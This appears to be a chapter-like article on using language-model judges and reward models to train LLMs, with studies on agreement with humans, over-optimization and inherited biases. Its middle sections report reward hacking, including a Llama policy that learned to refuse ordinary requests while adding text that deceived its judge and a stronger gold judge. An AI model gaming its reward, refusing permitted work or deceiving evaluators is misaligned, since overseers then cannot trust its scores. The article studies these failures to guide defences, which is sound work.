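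Wen and colleagues also used the reward model trained on human labels to filter GPT-4o's labels, and they balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses. A model trained on the cleaned data correctly ranked 82.6% of response pairs from real requests, and combining it with the human data raised this to 83.2%. GPT-4o's labels missed some of what Chinese speakers preferred, but a fairly small human dataset was enough to recover most of it.

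### Sixty pairs of stories

A reward model for Chinese can at least learn from preferences that many people share, but shared preferences about fiction may be weak. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared stories by reasoning models with stories by models not trained to reason. For each of 20 story premises, the study paired DeepSeek-R1 with V3, and GPT-5 at each of two levels of reasoning effort with GPT-4o.

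Seven students of English or psychology read all 60 pairs without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story on five qualities, such as authenticity and emotional effect, and then overall, and they couldn't declare a tie.

The judge was an ensemble of language models from the Llama and Qwen families. It scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on the same qualities, and the story with the higher average won. The researchers had selected its models and prompts to match human ratings of older stories, where its scores correlated with people's at 0.64.

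| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, against GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, against GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 against V3 | 42.9% | 95.0% |
| All | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. If each reader had a 60% chance of preferring GPT-5's story in each pair, a majority of seven readers would choose it in about 71% of pairs, and a majority of a very large group would choose it in nearly all of them. Averaging several scores can also turn a small but consistent advantage into a win in almost every pair. R1's stories scored only 0.21 points higher than V3's on average, yet won 19 of 20 pairs.

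This can't explain the DeepSeek result, though, because the readers leaned toward V3. Their preference was weak enough to be due to chance, but they didn't show the judge's strong preference for R1. Readers and models also differed on the individual qualities. Readers gave 58.0% of their votes to the reasoning model, while each of the five model configurations in the ensemble favored it in 87.4 to 98.8% of the comparisons it didn't score as ties.

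The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain some of its preference for GPT-5. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of similar length, so the judge must have preferred R1 to V3 for some other reason.

On average, two readers agreed on the better story only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, since they spent several minutes on a typical pair and all seven agreed on three of the pairs. Most were also consistent about which qualities mattered to them. Some cared more about engagement and authenticity, while others weighed nearly every quality.

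The study is small, with readers from one university and one story per model for each premise. It also tested judges that score stories one at a time, whereas V3 compared responses directly for R1's training. And Motwani and colleagues found that training on AI comparisons can improve fiction in readers' judgment. The risk is that a judge can assign high confidence to differences that readers don't notice or don't agree on.

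### What it takes to have people label everything

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected preferences from people instead of AI for 40,476 pairs of responses, with three to five people judging each pair. The more than 6,400 raters came from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, work experience in software to judge code, and fluency to judge responses in languages other than English. They could search the internet but not use language models.

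The paper doesn't give a price for human labels. At the rate Lee and colleagues used, $0.11 per 50 words, paying one person to read a conversation and two responses of average length would cost roughly $2. With at least three judgments per pair, the total would be about a quarter of a million dollars, and specialists usually cost more.

Reward models trained on the data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best results reported for earlier reward models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model's Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 after training with one of these reward models. But a language model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, so the score doesn't measure how much people like them.

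Wang and colleagues calculated the raters' high agreement score (0.89, where 1 is perfect) after keeping only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. If five people rate a pair +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favor the second response, the dataset keeps the first three ratings and drops the two that favor the first response. This makes the labels cleaner, but they can then hide differences in taste, just as a model judge's labels can.

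### How an average hides disagreement

High overall agreement with people can hide chance-level agreement on some kinds of request. Suppose four-fifths of the pairs are factual requests and the rest are condolence letters and other personal writing. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of the factual pairs and 50% of the personal ones has an overall agreement of 82%, about the same as agreement between people on MT-Bench.

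He and colleagues found this kind of variation in human ratings too. Six people rated how well descriptions of code changes captured what changed and why. For nearly half the descriptions, the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. The raters' alpha on these was between 0.24 and 0.40, compared with about 0.8 on descriptions where the ratings differed by only one point.

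Model judges are also less reliable when people are unsure. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.3 70B label pairs of summaries for which human raters had recorded their confidence. The less confident the rater was, the less often the model chose the same summary.

Some studies' finding that model judges do better than people on the most disputed items can be an artifact of how the items were selected. If researchers select items because the raters disagreed, those raters will necessarily look bad on them, while the judge had no part in the selection. He et al. checked this by treating one human rater as the judge and selecting items on which the others disagreed. On disputed code summaries, that rater showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo.

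Differences in taste cause another problem, because training on a judge's labels can turn a slight majority preference into a strong one. Suppose 60% of people prefer a plain condolence letter to an ornate one. A judge that always picks the plain letter agrees with people 60% of the time, which is the most any fixed choice can achieve. But the labels no longer show that 40% of people disagree. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap in reward between the two letters depends on the share p of labels that favor the plain one:

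gap = log( p / (1 − p) )

The gap is about 0.41 if 60% of the labels favor the plain letter and about 3.9 if 98% do. A reward model trained on the judge's labels would therefore give plainness almost ten times as much weight, and plainness could outweigh other qualities that people care about more.

### What a judge knows beyond its verdict

A judge's internal activations sometimes predict human preferences better than its verdicts do. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes pairs in which the worse response looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with people's labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the responses. The researchers then used some of the human labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a judge's activations as input. It predicted the remaining labels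 with 84.6% accuracy.

Part of the probe's accuracy came from simple cues. Always choosing the shorter response would have been right on 79.9% of these pairs, so a probe could do well by learning to prefer short answers. When the researchers removed the influence of length, position, formatting and similar features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 50.7%, so the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts didn't reflect.

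The probe's advantage was much smaller on ordinary conversations. It reached 63.1% on pairs from Chatbot Arena, compared with 61.6% for verdicts averaged over both orders. It did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data, and it gave no advantage when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric.

The gain was largest on benchmarks where length alone predicted the human label well, which developers can check before training a probe. They still need human labels to train the probe, so this method makes better use of human judgments but doesn't replace them.

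### Checking a judge before training

A developer can have people label a sample of pairs and compare their choices with the judge's, separately for each kind of request and each language. The sample for each category has to be reasonably large. If the true agreement rate is p, a sample of n pairs has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 pairs and 5.5 points with 200. Testing ten categories, with 200 pairs per category and three raters per pair, would require 6,000 human judgments and cost about $4,000 at Lee and colleagues' price for short summaries.

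With several raters per pair, the developer can leave one out and compare how often that person and the judge each agree with the rest, as He and colleagues did. Suppose the judge agrees with people on letters 58% of the time. If people agree with each other 60% of the time, a better judge won't help much, but if they agree 85% of the time, the judge is missing something that people share. The sample should also include pairs that a threshold like DeepSeek's would discard, because the judge looks more reliable on the remaining pairs than it is on close calls.

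A stronger model's labels aren't a good substitute for human labels in this check. Wen and colleagues made a second version of their benchmark, using GPT-4o's labels instead of human ones. Across 26 reward models, scores on that version predicted less accurately which models would select responses that people liked. But disagreement between model judges can show where human labels are most needed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people judge 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because model judges disagreed about them. The people all agreed on some pairs, but on others only 40% of their judgments matched. The sample is too small and selective to show how often this happens.

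The developer should also show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often its verdict changes in each category, since position bias varies with the task. This check needs no human labels, so it can cover far more pairs than the human audit.

Finally, the reward model needs testing on responses from the policy it will train, because they may differ from those in the preference pairs. Wen and colleagues did something similar by sampling 32 responses to each prompt from one model and using a reward model to select the best. People had compared every response with a fixed baseline, so the team could check whether people liked the selected responses. If people like the selected letters no better than random ones, the reward gives the policy no useful training signal for letters. If the selections are good, a short training run like the one Lamparth and colleagues propose can show whether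 they stay good once the policy starts to change.

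## What happens when training against the judge goes on too long?

When DeepSeek trained with its helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while the policy got worse at Codeforces programming problems. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as an example of reward hacking. To avoid this, DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 steps of R1's training.

The reward model scored responses to general requests, such as letters and stories. Codeforces is a useful separate check because tests determine whether a program works, so a flaw in the reward model can't inflate the result. DeepSeek attributes the decline on Codeforces to the policy learning to satisfy the reward model's biases, which hurt its complex reasoning. The policy might also have lost some coding skill by practicing other tasks, and the two curves don't show how much each cause contributed.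 They also don't show whether the policy's letters got worse, and DeepSeek reports no human ratings from this run.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code partly because of reward hacking and partly because retraining them to keep up with the policy takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. Rule-based rewards made it possible to train R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, 26 times as long as R1 trained with preference rewards.

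### Why quality can fall while the reward rises

A reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data. Suppose that in this data, condolence letters with two personal memories usually beat letters with none, and no letter has more than three. The reward model may learn that more memories are better. A policy trained against it could then write letters with twenty, which the reward model scores very highly because no training example showed that a letter can have too many. Continuing to train after real quality starts to fall is called over-optimization.

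Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to cause such a fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a reward equal to true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions and we measure them from their averages, then

expected quality = reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, each extra point of reward still brings 0.8 points of quality on average. But for quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the training data.

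### The gold-judge experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

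The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

gold score = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The constant α reflects how quickly the score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

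With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the peak is 1.36, at a distance of 2.7. Lowering β to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to a distance of 4.5. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α, so policies could train against them for longer and improve more.

Training a reward model on four times as many comparisons also gave a much better result, but training it four times on the same comparisons was no better than training on them once. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

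*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) measured the effect of data more precisely by training small reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, increasing DeepSeek's 66,000 pairs tenfold would raise the gain by only about 10%. By the same theory, the safe KL divergence would grow by about 21%.

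This result comes from selecting or reweighting responses from a fixed model, without training a policy. Still, it suggests that collecting more preference pairs is an inefficient way to make longer training safe.

Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for policies that could manipulate the reward model. They thought their own models were too weak to do this. In a later experiment with the same design, a policy misled even the gold judge.

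### Training against judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that score immediately. The gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The team used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

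The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then trained with GRPO, using a reward based on how close each predicted score was to the gold score:

reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that was off by one point earned 0.99, and one off by three earned 0.89. In practice, this second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their output in the right format.

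The team then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The policies answered without a chain of thought. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking the reward. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

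The reasoning judges with four and eight billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster, and didn't fall. Reasoning helped less in the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters. Policies trained against it still got worse in the end, though not as much as those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

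### High scores for useless answers

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama policy had started refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusals as correct. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected.

The judging prompt already included a warning about responses written to manipulate the score. The team rewrote it several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still missed it.

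The responses also misled a judge that wasn't used in training. GPT-4.1 compared the policies' responses with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark whose judging prompt DeepSeek used. On the creative-writing part, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 92.4% for OpenAI's o3. On the difficult technical prompts, it scored only 39.1%. The other two policies did worse on the benchmark, so the starting model seems to matter.

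This result shows that a gold judge can miss hacking. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a falling gold score revealed the hacking. Here the hacking raised the gold score, and the researchers discovered it only by reading the responses. A developer who checks a policy with a stronger judge could therefore mistake deception of that judge for progress.

Reinforcement learning tries many variations and reinforces whatever scores well, so an 8-billion-parameter policy can find weaknesses in a much larger model without understanding them or planning to exploit them. This may also explain the sudden rise after 700 to 1,000 steps, since the policy would have needed time to come across a strategy that worked.

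R1 probably didn't learn to refuse ordinary requests, because people on Chatbot Arena ranked it highly and would have noticed. Its reward model was also more like the non-reasoning judges, since it gave a score without writing an assessment. But DeepSeek and other developers have since moved to judges that write assessments, so they have more reason to read their policies' outputs.

### Why agreement scores didn't predict the outcome

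Developers usually choose a judge by how well it agrees with trusted labels. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges with nearly identical agreement had very different effects on training. They measured agreement as Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
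| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deception |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising, through deception |

The non-reasoning judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five judges, but policies still hacked it. The gold judge wrote these rubrics separately for each prompt. They raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but didn't make the trained judge much harder to exploit. So a rubric can help a judge assess ordinary responses without protecting it from unusual ones.

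The agreement test missed this because, like any fixed benchmark, it didn't include what the policies wrote after a thousand steps of training.

Learning from the gold judge's reasoning made the biggest difference. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way had almost the same agreement as the 8-billion-parameter judge trained only with reinforcement learning, but only the smaller judge produced policies with high gold scores. This may be because a judge that copies the gold judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a response that misleads one tends to mislead the other. A judge that learned to reason by itself may have different weaknesses, and the gold judge can give a low score to a policy that exploits them. If this is right, the high gold scores are weak evidence of which judge was better at recognizing a good answer.

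Longer reasoning also raised the gold scores. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote an average of 43, 200 or 982 tokens before scoring. Policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked the reward most severely. Those trained with the 200-token judge got higher gold scores, and those trained with the 982-token judge got the highest. Because the gold judge could be deceived, we can't tell whether longer reasoning would have produced answers that people liked more.

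### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

The researchers also tried judges that compare two responses. For each prompt, the Llama policy wrote eight responses, and the reward for each was the share of the other seven that it beat. This took about six times as long as scoring the responses one at a time, so they ran only a small experiment.

Again, the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge hacked the reward, and the one trained with a reasoning judge scored highly by misleading judges, this time about what the user had asked for. The second policy reached 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the difficult technical prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. These scores include Arena-Hard's style correction, which adjusts for features like length but not for false claims about the request. Without the correction, the scores were 99.2% and 97.2%.

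Pairwise judging does not by itself prevent a policy from exploiting the judge. It may even give the policy another way to do so, because a response can win by making the other one look worse.

### When to stop

Stopping early is the simplest remedy, and DeepSeek used it for R1. It works if the developer can tell when quality starts to fall, which requires a measure that the policy can't exploit the way it exploits the reward. Scores on Codeforces problems revealed one kind of damage, but no similar test exists for the quality of a letter.

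A developer who sets a fixed limit, like DeepSeek's 400 steps, doesn't need such a measure during the run, but the right limit depends on the setup. Liu and colleagues' policies changed most after step 700, so stopping at 400 would have avoided the worst of the deception. But their steps aren't equivalent to DeepSeek's because the models, batch sizes and learning rates differed. A developer could instead have people read a sample of responses every hundred steps, especially those with the highest rewards. That would have exposed the Llama policy's refusals immediately, though subtler problems would be harder to spot.

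The drawback of stopping early is that it gives up any improvement that longer training with a better reward would have brought.

### Does the KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which should help in theory by discouraging the policy from moving to unfamiliar text, had the same effect as ending training early. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but for a given distance moved, the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

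Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on the Llama policy with their largest non-reasoning judge, using weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy hacked the reward at every weight. DeepSeek used a weight of 0.001 for R1, which is further evidence that the 400-step limit mattered more than the penalty.

### Collecting fresh labels

A developer can also retrain the reward model on newly labeled responses from the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath. In the condolence example, the new data would include letters with twenty memories, and a good judge would reject them.

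Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If a policy travels a distance d and the developer replaces the reward model at regular intervals, so that k reward models each cover an equal part of it, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a policy at a distance of 2.7 has a gold score of 1.36. Replacing the reward model halfway would add about 0.94 to that score. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and the distances add up.

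Retraining on fresh labels also assumes that those labels are right. They correct a reward model where it differs from its judge, but not where the judge differs from people. If V3 overrated letters with twenty memories, its new labels would repeat the mistake. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gold judge would have labeled the deceptive responses as good, so retraining on its labels would have made the problem worse. Kimi K2's critic avoids this on tasks where a program supplies the new labels, but other tasks need people or a judge with different weaknesses.

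### Training a reward model on its own failures

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method for finding a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. REFORM uses the reward model itself to guide the search, so developers don't need to know its weaknesses in advance.

To find good responses that the reward model underrates, researchers start with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, they take its most likely next tokens and choose one mainly for its low reward, while keeping the text fluent. The reward model scores the finished response poorly, but the response should still be good because every token was likely under the language model. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, they use a language model trained on swapped labels and choose tokens mainly for high reward.

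They do this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranks most confidently. They keep only the new responses that the model ranks wrongly against the original pair, add them to the data with the correct labels, and train a new reward model. In their experiments on two safety datasets, this increased the number of pairs by about 10%.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) then tested the reward models on responses altered by padding, repetition, capital letters or misspelled harmful words. The retrained models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. In the version published in July 2026, they report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45% across two reward models. On 512 ordinary pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or three and nine more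 mistakes.

When Gemini judged how harmful their responses were, policies trained with the new reward model did as well as or slightly better than those trained with the original. But the researchers stopped reinforcement learning early in this test, so it doesn't show whether REFORM would let a developer train for longer. They also don't claim that the method finds every weakness. It finds failures of the original reward model, and a policy trained for a thousand steps against the new one may find new failures.

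REFORM also depends on correct labels for the responses it generates. The researchers labeled each response automatically, according to which language model wrote it, and used Gemini and GPT-4 to check how often the labels were appropriate. They suggest that people could label the examples instead. This would be a good use of limited human effort, because the reward model gets every one of these examples wrong.

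### Using several judges

Liu and colleagues also suggest combining several judges or prompts, so that a response must satisfy all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups of reward models reduced over-optimization. But a group helps only if its members make different mistakes, and the Llama policy misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 without being trained against either. Before relying on a group of judges, a developer could train a policy against one judge and check whether the others reject the responses that exploit the first.

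## What does the trained model inherit from its judge?

A policy can pick up a judge's tastes and mistakes without reward hacking, because the reward can work as built while the judge's own standard is flawed. If V3 prefers stiff, formal condolence letters, R1 will learn to write them, and asking V3 to check the letters again won't reveal a problem.

R1 could easily have inherited traits from V3, its judge. The two models share a base model, and the reward model trained on V3's judgments has the same architecture as R1. V3 also wrote or reworded part of R1's fine-tuning data.

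### What carries over to new questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) examined which of a grader's verdicts affect a policy's answers to new questions. The policies were a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which either gave a short factual answer or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Each policy trained with GRPO on 750 questions for 120 steps, then answered about 750 new ones. Across the 814 runs, the graders included an answer key, five open judges about the size of the policies, the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

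A grader's verdicts on individual answers had little effect on how the policy answered new questions. One grader accepted 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern that a model could learn. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, but only about 35% of the policy's wrong answers to new questions. The policy had memorized the individual mistakes that the grader rewarded.

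Correct verdicts carried over to new questions just as poorly. The researchers compared the trained policies with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers to each question and abstained where they agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key or with Sonnet chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did with this rule. The grader's knowledge corrected only about one extra answer in a hundred. A reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and the policy can't consult the grader on a new question.

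The judge's verdicts on one kind of question had a much larger effect. In one dataset, 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of them correctly before training, but a judge based on Qwen 3.5 rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known before training, but for only 1% of the capitals of present-day states.

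When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten them. The judge also recognized "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, giving it a 96% probability of being correct. But at the usual threshold of 50%, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that policies never learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of answers, which meant an answer needed a probability above 98%.

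A few verdicts matter so much partly because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose the policy answers "Rome" in seven of eight attempts at a question and "I don't know" in the other. If the judge rejects "Rome", the rewards are seven zeros and one 0.5, which gives "I don't know" an advantage of about 2.65 and each "Rome" about −0.38. If the judge accepts "Rome", the signs reverse. A wrong rejection therefore pushes the policy strongly toward abstaining, both on that question and on others with similar wording.

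To confirm the cause, the researchers copied a judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve verdicts about former states. With a judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of new questions about the capitals of former states when the judge accepted all twelve training answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. With a stricter judge, rejecting just four of the twelve raised the refusal rate from 31% to 85%.

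The policies also amplified the judges' tendencies. When Llama correctly named the capital of a former state, a judge based on OLMo 2 rejected the answer 84% of the time, compared with 46% for present-day states. The policy trained with that judge refused to name 89% of the former-state capitals it had known and 5% of the present-day ones.

Such a loss would not show up in the usual summary figures, because the strict judges changed which questions the policies refused but barely changed how many. Policies trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies whose grader rejected right answers at random.

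The trained models also inherited the form of their answers from the judge. Rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. An inherited habit can be useful. With the OLMo judge, Llama began answering one dataset's questions in full sentences, and about a third of the answers it used to get wrong became right.

The table shows how much of an effect on the training questions also appeared on new ones.

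| What the grader's errors depended on | Share that carried over |
|---|---|
| Nothing a model could detect | 1% |
| One judge's acceptance of particular wrong answers | 9% |
| The length of the answer | 67% |
| The kind of question | 77–87% |

### Does this apply to helpfulness?

A helpfulness reward differs from this setup in ways that could weaken the effect. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a judge that gives low scores to every poem in dialect also lowers the group's average, and the policy learns nothing from the low scores. The policy changes only if it sometimes does something the judge scores higher, such as writing the poem in standard language. In Yue and Vance's experiments, "I don't know" was always such an alternative. The losses also depended on a strict threshold, and were small or absent with most judges at the usual 50%. R1's helpfulness reward has no acceptance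 threshold.

The reward model probably passes on V3's general tendencies better than its individual verdicts. Training used each of the 66,000 pairs once, so one odd verdict had little influence, while a preference that recurred in hundreds of pairs could affect the scores of every later response.

The closest parallel in R1's training is the safety reward. Each response in its data was labeled "safe" or "unsafe", and the policy could always refuse. If a dozen good answers about medicine doses had been wrongly labeled unsafe, R1 might have learned to refuse such questions in general. Yue and Vance took a first step toward testing this with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. The two judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't cluster in any category, so the researchers had no blind spot to study and didn't train a policy.

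The experiments also used a KL penalty of 0.2, which is 200 times the penalty used to train R1. Without a penalty, 22% to 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it. So the finding that a grader's individual verdicts barely change a model's knowledge may not hold for training like R1's.

### Can a judge pass on a hidden trait?

A developer could notice former states and long answers, but a model might also inherit traits that are harder to spot. In earlier work on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's favorite animal, although the numbers have nothing to do with animals.

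Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preference labels can do the same. A neutral Qwen model with seven billion parameters wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt, and a second copy acted as the judge. The researchers compared how likely the judge was to write each list when told that it loved cats, for example, with how likely it was under a neutral instruction. They labeled the list whose probability the first instruction raised most as chosen and the one it raised least as rejected.

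Training on these pairs with DPO made the first model more likely to pick the judge's animal, and swapping the labels made it less likely. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. However, subtracting the neutral probability isolates the trait far more cleanly than ordinary judging does. In the team's preliminary tests, judges that gave written verdicts had weaker effects, and a judge biased only by its prompt had none.

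Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's whole score. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. Each model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge built from the same model scored this text by how likely the judge was to write it. The researchers had prompted or fine-tuned the judge to prefer one animal. They compared each run with another that started from the same weights but used a judge that preferred a different animal.

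They tested 48 combinations of policy, type of judge, type of list and animal pair, and excluded two in which the policy didn't follow the format. The trait reached the policy in 17 combinations at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and one more narrowly missed that threshold. In these cases, switching only the judge's animal changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 2 to 18%.

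Such changes rarely affected what the policy wrote. The researchers sampled answers in twelve combinations and found that two shifted toward the judge's animal, each by less than one percentage point. Neither shift remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

A rough formula shows what has to happen for a trait to pass. In one training step,

change in the policy's preference ≈ η × Σ Aᵢkᵢ

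Here η is the learning rate, Aᵢ is the advantage of list i, and kᵢ measures how much the policy's preference for the animal grows when list i becomes more likely. The trait passes only if the lists the judge favors tend to have a positive k. For example, judges favored invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and reinforcing such words can also make the name more likely. When Kim and Choi removed the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, which was only a few percent of the reward's variance, the transfer disappeared in both combinations they tested.

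Judges from the other model family also scored lists in a way that reflected their animal, but they favored different lists. The researchers detected no transfer in any of the 46 combinations with these judges, or in 16 tests with larger judges. Half of the larger judges belonged to the policy's own family, so sharing a family was not enough for transfer. In the cases where the researchers did detect transfer, the judge had the same base model as the policy.

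The researchers then made judges prefer rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, they found an effect in six of twelve combinations, but in two of those the policy moved away from the judge's trait. The policy's choice of answers shifted by at most about one percentage point.

V3 and R1 share a base model, as did the pairs in which traits passed from one model to the other. But V3 and R1 each went through extensive further training. V3 also judged helpfulness by writing verdicts rather than supplying likelihoods, and those verdicts reached R1 only through a separate reward model. The known effects are small even under favorable conditions, so V3's visible preferences probably influenced R1 much more than any traits passed this way.

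### Do judges favor text like their own?

A judge may show a preference for its own writing. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues reported that models judging news summaries favored their own, and that this preference was correlated with the models' ability to recognize their own summaries, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). But a model may be right to prefer its own summaries if they are better, so later studies counted only cases in which the judge's own response was the worse one.

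Roytburg and colleagues argue that even this isn't enough. A judge that failed a question will often be unsure which answer is better, and may pick a wrong one whoever wrote it. They reran four earlier studies with a control, replacing the judge's inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own worse answer 37.6% of the time, only 4.9 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' worse answers. Across all four studies, a judge's general uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

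Some self-preference remained. On AlpacaEval, it grew with the size of the Qwen judge, reaching 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 11.9 for the 32-billion-parameter one. This result covers only one model family on one benchmark, but it suggests that stronger judges aren't necessarily more impartial.

A newer test found self-preference in every model it covered. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. The researchers measured

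rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the author's own judge

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Since every judge ranked the same answers, a difference in quality can't explain this bias. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly, and leaving out the scoring criteria didn't remove it.

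Roytburg and colleagues compare one judge's votes on different authors' answers, while Ansari and colleagues compare different judges' rankings of one answer. A model that has wrongly learned that a certain drug is the best treatment will recommend it, then rank that answer highly because of the same error. This may not be favoritism toward an author, but it makes little difference for training because the policy would learn the same mistaken preference.

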